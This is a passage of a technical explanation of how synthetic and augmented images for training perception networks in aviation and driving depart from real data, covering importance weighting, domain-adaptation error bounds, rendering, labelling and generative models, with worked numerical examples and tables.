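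Missing inputs can go unnoticed when the written operational design domain (ODD) has the same gap as the data. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off system specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4, a limit that heavy cargo aircraft often exceed. If the developers forgot about cargo aircraft, they would discover the gap only in operation. In the same example, the data include too few recordings of take-offs below sea level, so the developers restrict the network to airports at sea level or above. Narrowing the ODD is a sound response, provided that the system is actually switched off outside it.

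Mistakes in handling data can cause gaps too. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "inlier" for data that ends up inside the ODD through an error, such as a mix-up of units, and is therefore hard to tell from valid data. For example, a rendering program might read a visibility of 3,000 feet as 3,000 metres and draw thin haze instead of fog. A range check would accept both values, and the set would contain less fog than recorded.

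Impossible inputs do less harm by themselves. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, tested this with points in a plane. The real points lay on a ring, and the synthetic points were spread over a disc that contained the ring, so many of them were where no real point could be. Small networks trained on the disc improved at nearly the same rate as networks trained on the ring. With few training points, however, the results from the disc varied much more between runs, because some training sets had hardly any points near the ring by chance. The researchers advise using far more synthetic examples than one would use real ones, which is usually feasible.

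### How frequencies change the error rate

Suppose a network has an error rate of 1% by day, 4% at dusk and 20% in fog. A developer tests it on a synthetic set split equally among the three conditions and measures an error rate of (1 + 4 + 20) / 3, or 8.3%. In service, 70% of the images show daylight, 25% dusk and 5% fog, so the error rate is 0.70 × 1% + 0.25 × 4% + 0.05 × 20%, or 2.7%.

Here the synthetic set makes the network look worse than it is, which may seem harmless. But wrong frequencies can also lead a developer to choose the wrong network. Suppose a second network has error rates of 2%, 4% and 14%. It wins on the synthetic set, with 6.7% against 8.3%, and loses in service, with 3.1% against 2.7%. (A developer might still prefer it if errors in fog are the dangerous ones, but that should be a deliberate choice.)

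Importance weighting corrects the frequencies. Each image gets the weight p/q, its probability in service divided by its probability in the synthetic set:

| Condition | Error rate | Share of synthetic set | Share in service | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1% | 1/3 | 70% | 2.10 |
| Dusk | 4% | 1/3 | 25% | 0.75 |
| Fog | 20% | 1/3 | 5% | 0.15 |

The weighted average is (2.10 × 1% + 0.75 × 4% + 0.15 × 20%) / 3 = 2.7%, the same as the rate in service. The same weights can be used in training by multiplying each image's loss by its weight. For a safety-critical system, a developer may want to weight the estimate but not the training, because a weight of 0.15 makes errors in fog count for little as the network learns.

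Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted images can dominate it. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By that rule, 3,000 images with the weights in the table give about the same precision as 1,800 drawn in the right proportions. If only 30 of the 3,000 showed daylight and the rest were split evenly between dusk and fog, the equivalent would be about 61. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes this large variance and adds that the method cannot be used where the training distribution does not cover the one in service.

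### What weighting cannot repair

If the synthetic set contains no fog, q is zero for foggy images and the weight p/q is undefined. Weighting the day and dusk images gives an estimate of 1.7%, which is only their contribution to the overall error rate. The estimate would still be 1.7% if the network failed on every foggy image and the true error rate were 6.7%.

Badly rendered fog is harder to notice than missing fog, because the set still has a weighted "fog" category and the calculation still yields an overall error rate of 2.7%. But that calculation uses the 20% error rate on rendered fog. If the network fails on 60% of images with real fog, the true overall rate is 4.7%. The set contains fog that could not occur in reality and lacks fog that does, and using the same name for both hides the problem. Weighting doesn't correct this, because it changes how much the foggy images count but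 not how they look.

Weighting by condition also assumes that the images within each condition are alike in both distributions. Avoiding that assumption would require a weight for each image, and nobody knows the probability of a particular photograph. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) describe the number of examples needed for such weighting as very unrealistic.

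### A limit on the error in service

The 2009 paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues offers a bound that doesn't require weights. It applies to classifiers that give one of two answers, such as whether a runway is in view. In its basic form it states:

error on P ≤ error on Q + ½ d + λ

The error on Q is the error rate on synthetic images, which the developer can measure.

The divergence d measures how much the two distributions differ for the kind of classifier in use. Any two classifiers that the training could produce disagree with each other at some rate on synthetic images and at some rate on real ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all possible pairs of classifiers, so it lies between 0 and 2.

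λ is the error of the best joint model. That is the one classifier with the lowest sum of errors on synthetic and real images, and λ is that sum. It is large if the two kinds of image need conflicting answers. For instance, if a program labels runways hidden by rendered fog as "runway" while people label equally foggy photographs as "no runway", no classifier can do well on both.

The proof takes three steps. Call the trained classifier h and the best joint model h*.

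1. On real images, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree.
2. That rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher on real images than on synthetic ones.
3. On synthetic images, the rate of disagreement is at most the error of h plus the error of h*.

Adding these terms gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the two errors of h*. For example, a classifier with a 2% error on synthetic images would have an error of at most 6% in service if ½ d were 0.03 and λ were 0.01.

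Two of the three terms are hard to obtain. Measuring λ takes labelled real images, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough of those would not need to adapt a classifier from other data. They drop λ in their own experiments because it is small for their task, classifying product reviews as positive or negative. A developer of a perception system would have to argue that λ is small for their own task.

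### Putting numbers into the bound

Ben-David's group approximates the divergence with a proxy that needs no labels. The developer trains a second classifier, a discriminator, to tell synthetic images from real ones. If e is the average of its error rates on synthetic and real images, the proxy divergence is 2(1 − 2e). A discriminator that does no better than chance has e = 0.5, which gives a proxy divergence of 0.

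If the discriminator is wrong on 5% of the images, the proxy divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.10) = 1.8, and half of that is 0.9. The bound is therefore at least 90% before the other two terms are added, which is too high to be useful. The divergence term would fall to 0.05 only if the discriminator were wrong on 47.5% of the images.

Current image generators are far from matching the distribution of real photographs. Odunlami's group captioned 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears with a vision-language model and gave the captions to four recent generators. Three recreated the full set, and the fourth made 1,000 images. Many of the results looked photorealistic to people, but a neural network distinguished real from generated images with near-perfect accuracy.

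The proxy is only a rough guide to the d in the bound, and it errs on the low side. Training may not find the best discriminator, and even the best one measures a simpler divergence that is never larger than d. Computing an upper limit for d is intractable even for simple linear classifiers. A high proxy is therefore good evidence that the bound is useless, but a low one may just mean that the discriminator was weak. The version of the bound for finite samples also has a term for sampling error. For the review classifiers, which had a complexity of 1,601 on the theory's scale, that term would be nearly 10 with 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each side, even though the quantity being bounded cannot exceed 1.

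A network may still work on real images when the bound is vacuous, because the bound covers the worst case over every pair of classifiers that training could conceivably produce, and ordinary training produces much less extreme ones. A discriminator may also separate synthetic images from real ones using sensor noise or compression marks that don't affect whether a runway is in view. Odunlami's group trained 90 network designs on the generated animal pictures alone. For each generator, networks with lower error on synthetic images also tended to have lower error on real ones. For the best generator, a straight line accounted for 92% of the variation.

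That result is encouraging for ranking networks, but a straight line can have any slope and starting point, so it doesn't imply that the two error rates are equal. The test was also easy, because the generators copied real photographs one by one and the content of the two sets matched by design. The same researchers also moved synthetic points gradually away from real ones in a plane. A shift that removed one class from the training data raised the error to the level of guessing almost at once. At one intermediate distance, the best training runs were still as accurate as possible and the worst were no better than chance. Low error on the synthetic points did not distinguish the good runs from the bad ones.

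### What no learning method can do

By the earlier bound, a small divergence and a small λ are together enough for a method trained on labelled examples from Q to work well on P. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that covariate shift plus only one of these two conditions is not enough, even if the method also has unlabelled examples from P. For any such method and any number of examples, they can construct a case where the method has at least an even chance of being wrong on at least half of the images in service.

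A simple example uses points on a line. The synthetic points are at odd multiples of a small step and are all labeled 0, while the real points are at even multiples and are all labeled 1. A simple classifier can barely distinguish the two sets, and the labels never contradict each other because no point belongs to both. Yet a classifier with no errors on one set is wrong on nearly all of the other. Real and synthetic images likewise practically never match pixel for pixel, so guaranteeing that identical images have identical labels does little to rule out this kind of failure.

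Another pair of examples shows how reweighting can backfire. Synthetic points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and real points only from 0.95 to 1. The synthetic labels are 1, except between 0.85 and 0.95, where they are 0. The classifier outputs 1 below a threshold and 0 above it, and only the threshold can be adjusted. Without weights, the best threshold is 0.85, which misclassifies 5% of the synthetic points. With weights that favour the region of the real points, the best threshold is 1.

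If the real labels are 1, the weighted classifier is always right on the real points and the unweighted one always wrong, and if the real labels are 0, the reverse is true. A learner with only synthetic labels and unlabelled real points receives the same data in both cases, so that data can't determine whether it should reweight. The researchers turn this into a proof that holds under covariate shift by interleaving real and synthetic points as before.

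These are worst cases, and extra assumptions can exclude them. Odunlami and colleagues assume that neither the network's output nor the true probability of a label can change abruptly between similar images. If the network is correct on a synthetic image, it is then also correct on every image within a certain radius, which is larger where the network is more confident. The extra error in service is at most the probability that a real image falls outside all these neighbourhoods. For a large network, the limit on abrupt changes is probably loose, which makes the neighbourhoods small and the guarantee weak.

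Unlabelled camera images help as well. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. But in some settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled images collected in service, which are much cheaper than labelled ones.

### Theory on mixing real and synthetic data

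With some labelled real images, a developer can train on both kinds and decide how much each should count. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse training that minimises

α × (error on real examples) + (1 − α) × (error on synthetic examples)

The best α depends on the numbers of real and synthetic examples, the complexity of the classifier and the total mismatch A, which combines half the divergence with λ. For the review task, the paper uses a complexity of 1,601 and a mismatch of 0.715. With 1,000 real and 10,000 synthetic examples, its formula gives an α of about 0.27, so each real example should count nearly four times as much as a synthetic one.

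Once the number of real examples exceeds the complexity divided by A², here about 3,130, the best α is 1, which means ignoring the other data even if it is unlimited. Data from the wrong distribution cannot push the error below some fixed level, and once real data alone gets below that level, adding the other data only does harm. The exact cut-off should not be applied to image networks, because it comes from minimising a loose bound. For a classifier with a complexity of one million and the same mismatch, it would be nearly two million real images.

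A more recent theory paper, *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), also finds an error that more synthetic data cannot remove. In its toy model, the error from synthetic training is δ² + σ²/M, where M is the number of synthetic examples. The noise term σ²/M shrinks as M grows, but the mismatch term δ² stays the same. When training mixes synthetic and real data, the damage from mismatch grows with the square of the synthetic share, so doubling the share roughly quadruples the damage. Mismatch has much less effect when training uses synthetic data first and real data afterwards.

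*Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2025) derives the ratio of synthetic to real data that minimizes error. Some synthetic data makes training more stable, but too much pulls it towards the wrong distribution, so error falls and then rises as the share of synthetic data grows. In the paper's basic model, the best amount of synthetic data grows more slowly than the amount of real data. With sixteen times as many real examples, the best number of synthetic examples is only about eight times as large.

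The theory is less useful for computing the ratio in a particular case. For a set of brain scans, the formula gave about 2 synthetic images per real one, close to the best ratio in the experiment, but it gave 0.12 after the usual rescaling of pixel values. Shidani and colleagues list this sensitivity as a limitation. They also consider real recordings that come from somewhere other than where the network will be used, such as a different group of clinics. Synthetic data then deserves more weight if it is closer than the recordings to the conditions of use. A rendered image of a night approach may be better training data for night landings than a real photograph taken at noon.

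Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, weigh the harm from mismatch against the benefit of a larger training set. Leaving out constants and the other terms of their bound, adding 10,000 generated images to 10,000 real ones lowers the sampling term from 0.010 to about 0.007. The bound would therefore improve only if the mismatch were below 0.003, so small that even a perfect discriminator would be right only 50.15% of the time. Generated images helped in many of their experiments despite a much larger mismatch, so Kua and Song use the bound to explain trends, not to predict results.

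One of their results doesn't depend on that bound. The gain from synthetic data can't exceed the difference in error rate between the network trained only on real data and the best network of the same kind. If the first has an error rate of 3% and the best possible is 2%, synthetic data can lower the error rate by at most one percentage point.

### Why augmented data inherits gaps

Augmentation alters existing recordings, so it usually doesn't add what they lack. Making 50 altered versions of each of Chigot and colleagues' 1,000 real training images would produce 50,000 images, all from the same 19 airports. The larger number can give a false sense of coverage, and the sampling formula at the start of this section no longer applies because the images are not independent draws.

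An alteration can add information that the recordings lack, but only information the developer already has. Mirroring adds the knowledge that a reversed scene is also possible, and a fog formula adds some of the physics of fog. Darkening a daytime photograph adds only the knowledge that night is dark, so the runway lamps in the picture stay off. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, make the general point that augmentation and synthetic data widen the range of training images, but conditions that nobody anticipated may still fall outside it.

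The same limit applies to a generative model trained only on the developer's own recordings. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that such a model learns the patterns in its data, including the imbalances, and may amplify them. It can still improve a network by smoothing what the network learns, but it has no information about conditions missing from the recordings. Kua and Song's experiments fit this account. Their generators were trained only on the classifier's own training images, and ordinary augmentation, such as cropping and colour changes, matched most of the largest gains with the same amount of training.

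Information about missing conditions has to come from outside the dataset, such as from another operator's recordings, a physical model, or a generator trained on a much wider collection of photographs. Kulynych and colleagues point out that the developer then has to show that the outside source contains those conditions. A general image generator has probably learned from many photographs of fog, but perhaps very few of a foggy runway seen from a cockpit.

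### What a good score on synthetic test images shows

If the test images come from the same renderer or generator as the training images, a good score mainly shows that the network has learned Q. Odunlami's group built an extreme case by training classifiers on generated animal pictures with correct labels and on real photographs with reversed labels. One of the resulting networks was wrong on 99.25% of real images, while the error on synthetic images stayed at or below 0.5%. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary training would almost never produce such a network, but a developer who tested only on synthetic images could not detect it.

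Kulynych's group describes a circular problem in which developers turn to synthetic data because they lack real images from service, but need those images to find out whether the synthetic data helped. Developers can get around this because testing takes far fewer images than training. A few hundred labelled real images may be enough for a useful check when training would take thousands.

Even a set of real images may contain too few examples of a rare condition to measure its error rate precisely. If a developer collects 500 real images in the proportions found in service, about 25 will show fog, and 5 errors among them would be compatible with a true error rate from 7% to 41%. Collecting equal numbers for day, dusk and fog would yield about 167 foggy images, and an error rate of 20% on those would narrow the range to roughly 14% to 27%. The developer can then use importance weighting to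 calculate the overall error rate in service. This weighting is much more reliable here than with the synthetic set, because the fog in these images is real.

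## How rendered and generated images are made, and where they depart from real ones

Rendering software computes both an image and its labels from a scene description that lists the objects, their positions and materials, the light sources and the camera. *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Song, He and colleagues, 2023) traces this practice to the 1960s, when researchers generated simple line drawings for vision algorithms. The first public synthetic dataset for driving, released in 2010, showed 18 urban road scenes in clear air and in four kinds of fog. In 2016 several groups began using game engines, the software that draws video game worlds, and these are still a common source of synthetic images.

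Rüter's toolchain for air-to-air refuelling is a good worked example because Rüter gives its settings in the thesis and later tests the result on real footage. The tanker trails a hose ending in a funnel-shaped basket called the drogue, and the pilot of the receiving aircraft steers a rod called the probe into it. The detector has to find the drogue in images from a camera on the receiving aircraft. The real footage, from the German armed forces' aircraft test centre, shows a Tornado jet behind an Airbus A400M. The rendered images were made with the game engine Unreal Engine 4.27.

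### Objects

A 3D model is usually a mesh of small triangles with pictures, called textures, stretched over it. Developers have to make or buy each model, so they often use the ones they already have. DLR had models of the drogue and of a tanker similar to the A400M but none of the Tornado, so it used a modified F-16 instead. The simulated hose was a straight line between tanker and drogue, although a real hose bends. Rüter accepted these simplifications because neither the probe nor the hose has a fixed place relative to the drogue in the images, so a detector should not need either one to find the drogue.

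That argument is incomplete because a detector also has to learn what is not a drogue. On the real footage, detectors trained on rendered images often put a box around the probe. Rüter suspects the cause was the simplified probe in the training images, which looked noticeably different from the real one. A detector trained on real images from the same camera rarely made this mistake. Many of the false boxes had low confidence, so a threshold could remove them. Rüter also suggests ignoring the area around the probe, but that would need care because the drogue is on the tip of the probe at contact.

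### Layout

For each image, a program chose the positions at random within limits taken partly from NATO's refuelling procedures. The receiver flew at 5,000 to 25,000 feet (about 1.5 to 7.6 kilometres) within 100 kilometres of a German airfield, heading in any direction. The procedures give no maximum for pitch and bank, so Rüter set a limit of 20 degrees either way. The drogue was up to 24 feet (7.3 metres) ahead of the probe tip, anywhere in the camera's view and sometimes outside it.

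This freedom can make a rendered set better than a recorded one. The real training footage came from a single approach and included few partly visible drogues, and the detector trained on it often missed them. The detectors trained on rendered images were better at finding them.

Drawing each value independently can also produce impossible scenes. The procedures give a hose length of 15 to 27 metres, and the program used this range for the distance from the drogue forward to the tanker. It then added an offset of up to 10.6 metres sideways and 3 to 5 metres in height. When all three distances are at their maximum, the straight line from drogue to tanker is √(27² + 10.6² + 5²), or about 29.4 metres, which is longer than the longest hose. This small excess probably does no harm here, but drawing positions independently in a street scene could put a pedestrian inside a parked car.

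### Materials and light

A material determines how a surface reflects light. For each visible point, a renderer has to work out how much light leaves the surface towards the camera:

L_out = L_emitted + ∫ L_in · r · cos θ dω

Here L_in is the light arriving from direction ω, r is how strongly the material reflects that light towards the camera, and θ is the angle between the incoming light and the perpendicular to the surface. The integral adds up the reflected light over all incoming directions. Most materials in a virtual world have a simple r and a clean texture, whereas real tarmac has patches, tyre marks and damp spots that each reflect light differently.

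The equation is hard to solve because the light arriving at one point has usually come from another surface, where the same equation applies. A path tracer estimates the result by following random light paths through the scene. Its error falls only with the square root of the number of paths, so halving the error takes four times as many. A game engine has to draw many images a second, so it usually takes shortcuts, such as computing direct sunlight properly but approximating light that has bounced off other surfaces. Shadows may then be too dark or too even, and reflections may lack objects outside the picture.

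Some datasets use the slower method. *Training and Validation of Visual Perception Functions for Autonomous Driving* (Hagn, 2024) uses two sets of synthetic street scenes, VALERIE and SynPeDS. The VALERIE images come from the path tracer Blender Cycles, while SynPeDS combines images from a physically based renderer with images from Unreal Engine.

For the refuelling images, the engine placed the sun according to date and time. Rüter's tools could not vary the light and weather at random, so each combination needed its own stored environment. Three dates, three times of day and three cloud settings made 27 environments, all in daylight. Once the environments were built, rendering 15,579 images, each with a second image for its labels, took about 3.75 hours, or less than a second per pair.

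### Lens, sensor and image processing

Most renderers imitate a pinhole camera, which has no lens. Everything in the rendered image is sharp, straight lines stay straight, and every pixel records exactly the light that reaches it. Real lenses blur the image and bend different colours by different amounts, which leaves coloured fringes along edges. Real sensors also add noise.

Lenses also distort images, which affects labels as well as appearance. Suppose a lens multiplies each point's distance from the image centre by 1 − 0.05r², where r is that distance divided by the focal length. In an image 1,024 pixels wide with a focal length of 887 pixels, a point at the left or right edge moves by about 8.5 pixels. A developer who adds this distortion to a rendered image has to move the labels too. If the rendered images have no distortion, the developer should correct the real images before the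 network receives them.

The last step turns light intensities into ordinary pixel values. Sunlit clouds can be thousands of times brighter than a shaded doorway, but an ordinary image has only 256 levels per colour. Cameras compress this range with a procedure called tone mapping, and those who publish real datasets often keep its details to themselves. Hagn's simulated camera lets the brightest 2% or so of the range go white and then brightens the dark areas. The sky loses detail that nobody needs, and pedestrians on a shaded pavement become easier to see. With a worse choice, the same pedestrians could disappear into black while their labels remained. (Matching such effects to a particular camera also reduces the loss of accuracy on real images, as a later section describes.)

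### Reading out the labels

To get the labels, Rüter used AirSim, a Microsoft plug-in that draws each scene a second time with one flat colour per class. The classes included the tanker, the hose, and the body and rim of the drogue. A program then put the tightest box around all the drogue pixels. This took eight hours, more than twice as long as drawing the images, though Rüter expects better code would speed it up.

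Labels can come from a game whose source code is secret. Song and colleagues describe how Richter's group did this in 2016 with *Grand Theft Auto V*. Their software sat between the game and the computer's graphics hardware and recorded which shapes, textures and drawing programs the game used for each part of the picture. Each combination had a signature that stayed the same across scenes, so a label given to an object once could be reused when the object appeared again.

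Such labels are exact only under the program's own rules for what to label. A box around the drogue's pixels covers only the visible part, while a person labelling a photograph might also estimate the hidden part. If the program has no minimum size, it also labels a drogue with only three pixels showing at the edge of the frame. Hagn adds that the software must also be free of errors.

### Differences in appearance

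Researchers commonly divide the difference between synthetic and real images into an appearance gap (how things look) and a content gap (what the images show). The clearest sign of an appearance gap is missing noise. KITTI is a collection of real driving images from Karlsruhe, and Virtual KITTI is a rendered copy of some of its scenes. Krump and Stütz (2020), as summarised by Rüter, found that a single measure of noise is enough to tell the two datasets apart, because the rendered images have almost no noise.

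A difference can be easy to detect without being harmful, so a later experiment by the same pair, using aerial images of vehicles, is better evidence. They matched the content of the real and synthetic images as closely as they could, and accuracy still dropped. Their earlier work attributes most of the difference to general colour and lighting and to the lack of noise and fine structure in synthetic images.

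Game engines seem to get shapes right more often than textures. Saleh and colleagues (2018), cited by Rüter, trained a network to judge from the silhouette alone whether an object came from a photograph or a game engine. They concluded that cars and people in game engines have realistic shapes but unrealistic textures, while backgrounds such as the sky look comparably real. Hofmeijer and colleagues report that work on PASTA, a training method, found that synthetic images vary less than real ones in their finest detail, probably because their textures are more limited. These texture differences matter because convolutional networks, long the standard design for vision, tend to rely more on texture than on shape.

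It's less clear that more realistic graphics would help. The paper on Synscapes, a path-traced street dataset, reports "strong evidence" that realism is important. Kiefer, Ott and Zell (2022) found that changing a simulator's graphics settings had only a small effect on the loss of accuracy for drone images. Both findings can be right, because higher settings in one simulator give sharper shadows and more leaves, but the textures still come from the same library and the camera still has no noise.

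### Differences in content

The same objects recur in virtual worlds because each new one costs money. In one project that Rüter cites, the simulator had 80 car models, while the real test set had 2,700 vehicles. Hagn found that networks trained on successive versions of VALERIE and SynPeDS recognised people in real German street scenes better as the number of different human figures grew. The network trained on all of VALERIE did less than 1% worse on people than one trained on real images from the same collection as the street scenes. Over all classes, however, no synthetic set came close to the real training set, which gave an mIoU of 82.34%.

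More images of the same figures helped much less. VALERIE gave higher scores than SynPeDS with far fewer images. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of figures, because the two datasets and their successive versions also differed in other ways, and the early versions of SynPeDS did as well as early VALERIE with few figures.

Object placement matters as well as variety. The score fell when the fourth batch of SynPeDS was added to the training data, and Hagn traced this to a strong bias in where its pedestrians appeared. To check for such bias, Hagn divided the image into a grid of 100 by 100 cells and counted how often each class appeared in each cell, for both the synthetic and the real set. This comparison needs labels but no trained network.

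Some rendered datasets lack whole classes of objects. The version of Virtual KITTI that Rüter used has no pedestrians or cyclists. For a drone that photographs villages from low altitude, Rüter's group built a virtual valley to resemble the one in Ruralscapes, a set of real aerial videos. They flattened the ground, lowered the mountains, and added a road, houses with many kinds of roof and facade, cars, fences and people. The valley had no construction vehicles, and the networks trained on it made confused predictions on a real test image of a building site.

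### Differences in labelling practice

Two datasets can also differ in what they count as the correct label. In the virtual valley, the program labelled every branch and leaf separately, and labelled the sky between the leaves as background. The people who labelled Ruralscapes drew around the whole crown of the tree and labelled everything inside it as vegetation.

Suppose a tree's outline encloses 1,000 pixels, sky shows through in 300 of them, and the human label marks all 1,000 as tree. A network that marked exactly the other 700 would have an IoU of 0.70 against that label, and training it to be more exact would not raise this score.

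Rüter's group therefore made the rendered labels coarser. They used max pooling, which labels a pixel "tree" if any pixel in a small window around it is a tree. This fills the gaps between branches but also expands the tree's outline. Buildings would have needed similar treatment, because the human labels marked individual houses in some images and whole built-up areas in others. Rüter thinks these labeling differences partly explain why the networks trained on rendered images scored badly on views where their answers looked reasonable by eye.

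Classes can differ in the same way. To compare KITTI with its virtual copy, Rüter had to merge cars, vans and trucks into "vehicle" and put pedestrians and cyclists under "other". A mismatch may remain even so, because the virtual set has a terrain class, which Rüter counted as ground, and the real set doesn't. A strip of grass beside the road could therefore be labeled ground in one set and vegetation in the other.

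A network trained on synthetic images that lack noise or pedestrians can make mistakes on real images. Correct predictions can also be counted as errors if the real images are labelled differently from the synthetic ones. Developers who see a poor score on real images should therefore check some of the supposed errors before they improve the graphics.

### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

A program can rebuild a scene from photographs taken from several positions, so a developer doesn't have to model it by hand. The textures and much of the lighting then come from the real place. The two common methods are neural radiance fields (NeRFs) and Gaussian splatting. A NeRF is a small neural network that returns the density at any point in the scene and the colour of that point from a given viewing direction. Gaussian splatting represents the scene with thousands or millions of blurred, partly transparent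 blobs of colour instead of a network.

Both methods compute a pixel by looking along a line from the camera and blending what lies on it, from front to back:

colour = Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ = αᵢ(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of the i-th blob or sample point and αᵢ is its opacity. If the first blob has an opacity of 0.6 and the second 0.5, their weights are 0.6 and (1 − 0.6) × 0.5 = 0.2, which leaves 0.2 for whatever is behind them. Training adjusts the colours, opacities and positions until the computed images match the photographs.

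*FalconApp* (Miao, Shen and Mitra, 2026) describes a phone app that generates training images from a video of an object. The user films the object for about two minutes while walking around it. A server rebuilds the object from blobs, separates it from its surroundings and places it in front of other reconstructed backgrounds, with random viewpoints, sizes and lighting. Because the program places the object itself, it can label every image with a mask and the object's position and orientation relative to the camera. It also makes images without the object, to discourage false detections. Making 1,000 images and training a network on them took less than 20 minutes per object on average.

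For each of five objects, the researchers tested on 200 unseen synthetic images and 200 real images. The table shows the average position error as a percentage of the object's size. The older method in the last two columns calculates position from points that a person selects and doesn't learn from synthetic images.

| Object | FalconApp, synthetic images | FalconApp, real images | Older method, synthetic images | Older method, real images |
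|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 24% | 43% | 52% | 82% |
| Quadrotor drone | 32% | 41% | 71% | 82% |
| Gate | 41% | 52% | 60% | 72% |
| Plane | 24% | 34% | 37% | 57% |
| Lamp | 71% | 85% | 62% | 72% |

FalconApp did worse on real images for every object. The older method did too, so the real images were probably harder, or the true positions in them were harder to measure. Only part of the increase in error can be due to training on synthetic images. Orientation errors also rose for all five objects, most for the car, from 0.27 to 0.83 radians (about 15 to 48 degrees). The masks overlapped well with the true ones on synthetic images, with an IoU between 0.62 and 0.83, but their accuracy on real images is unknown because nobody labelled those by hand. An error of 43% of an object's size may be acceptable in a quick demonstration but would be far too large for refuelling an aircraft.

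Reconstructions become less reliable as the virtual camera moves away from where the real one was. Training only compares the scene with the recorded images, so a wrong shape can remain if it looks right from the recorded positions. Suppose a car films a wall 20 metres ahead and the program places part of it at 22 metres, with colours that hide the error. The picture looks correct from the original lane, but if the virtual camera moves 2 metres sideways, that part appears out of place by 887 × 2 × (1/20 − 1/22), or about 8 pixels, with the focal length used earlier. Recordings from a moving car are prone to this error because all the viewpoints lie along one line. The program can at best guess at surfaces that were never filmed, such as the far side of a parked van. FalconApp avoids most of this problem by having the user walk around the object, but its tests did not measure how the error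 grows with distance from the filmed viewpoints.

A reconstruction also stores the scene's original lighting and shadows, so a car added later may be lit from the wrong side. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions both weaknesses as reasons for using a generative model instead.

### Images from generative models

Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program takes a real image z₀, usually in compressed form, and mixes it with random noise ε:

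z_t = √a · z₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

As the number a falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, the image goes from almost clean to almost pure noise. The model learns to predict the noise in the noisy image. To make a new image, it starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

The developer also controls the image by giving the model a condition, such as a text prompt, a map of the road seen from above or boxes showing where the vehicles should go. The boxes then serve as labels for the finished image, but they can be wrong because the model may put a car somewhere else, draw it smaller or leave it out.

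Generators are most likely to get small objects wrong, because the usual training objective averages the error over the whole image. A distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 25 high covers about 0.04% of an image of 1,024 by 576 pixels. Leaving out every such pedestrian would barely raise the average error. Zeng and colleagues add a penalty for errors in the object's region. Their system, Dream4Drive, also replaces the boxes with much fuller instructions, which leave the generator less room to deviate. It starts from a real driving video, renders a 3D model of the new object at a chosen place, and gives the generator that rendering along with the depth, surface directions and edges of the background.

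Generators can also add unwanted objects. The real street scenes in Hagn's tests show the Mercedes star on the bonnet of the recording car. When developers use a generator to make rendered images look like these scenes, it often adds the star, which the labels don't include. Hagn therefore considers such images unsuitable for testing, since an apparent detector error may really be a generator error. According to Song and colleagues, earlier generators also deformed objects, which made automatic labelling less practical.

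When an image editor adds an object to a driving scene, the object's size and position may differ from the plan. One remedy, used in *DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), is to measure the object in the edited image. A second model finds the object and draws a tight box around it, and a program fits a three-dimensional box to that box. The method also rejects an edit if too little has changed inside the box.

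The new label is closer to the picture, but it depends on assumptions about the typical size of each class and the shape of the road. These are needed because a flat box alone does not determine distance: a car 10% larger and 10% farther away looks the same size. If the program assumes a car is 10% too large, it will place it at 44 metres instead of 40. Nobody can measure the true distance, since the car exists only in the picture. The program also corrects only the first frame of a video. A video generator makes the rest from that frame and the corrected layout, so the labels for later frames again record what the generator was told to draw.

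### What driving world models have added to perception training

A driving world model, such as Wayve's GAIA or NVIDIA's Cosmos, is a generative model that produces video of traffic scenes, often for several cameras at once. The survey *3D and 4D World Modeling* (2025) lists perception training data, planning and simulation among the uses of these models. Zeng's group points out that most developers have concentrated on video quality and on how closely the video follows instructions. Far fewer have checked carefully whether training on the video improves a detector.

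The benchmark *WorldLens* (2025) takes perception networks trained on real data, runs them on generated video, and compares their outputs with the labels. A large drop in accuracy from real video means that the generated video departs from reality in a way that affects these networks. The generator may have failed to follow the layout, or followed it but produced strange-looking cars. A small drop suggests that the video matches its labels, but it doesn't show that training on the video would improve a detector.

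Zeng and colleagues found a flaw in earlier comparisons of detectors trained with and without synthetic data. Developers had often trained one detector on synthetic data and then on real data, and compared it with another trained only on the real data, so the first had trained for twice as long. They repeated the comparison with equal training on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short drives recorded with six cameras. Their method for generating synthetic data, Dream4Drive, added only 420 samples to the 28,130 in the real training set.

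| Training data | Length of training | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | Standard | 34.5 |
| Real and Dream4Drive | Standard | 36.1 |
| Real only | Double | 38.4 |
| Real and MagicDrive | Double | 35.4 |
| Real and DriveDreamer | Double | 35.8 |
| Real and Panacea | Double | 37.1 |
| Real and SubjectDrive | Double | 38.1 |
| Real and Dream4Drive | Double | 38.7 |

Training twice as long on the real data raised the score by 3.9 points, more than any of the four older generators in the table did. Dream4Drive did slightly better, but its lead shrank from 1.6 points to 0.3 with longer training. A lead that small could be chance, and only repeated training runs would show whether it is. The result for the older generators is more useful because it shows how easily the effect of extra training can be mistaken for a benefit of synthetic data.

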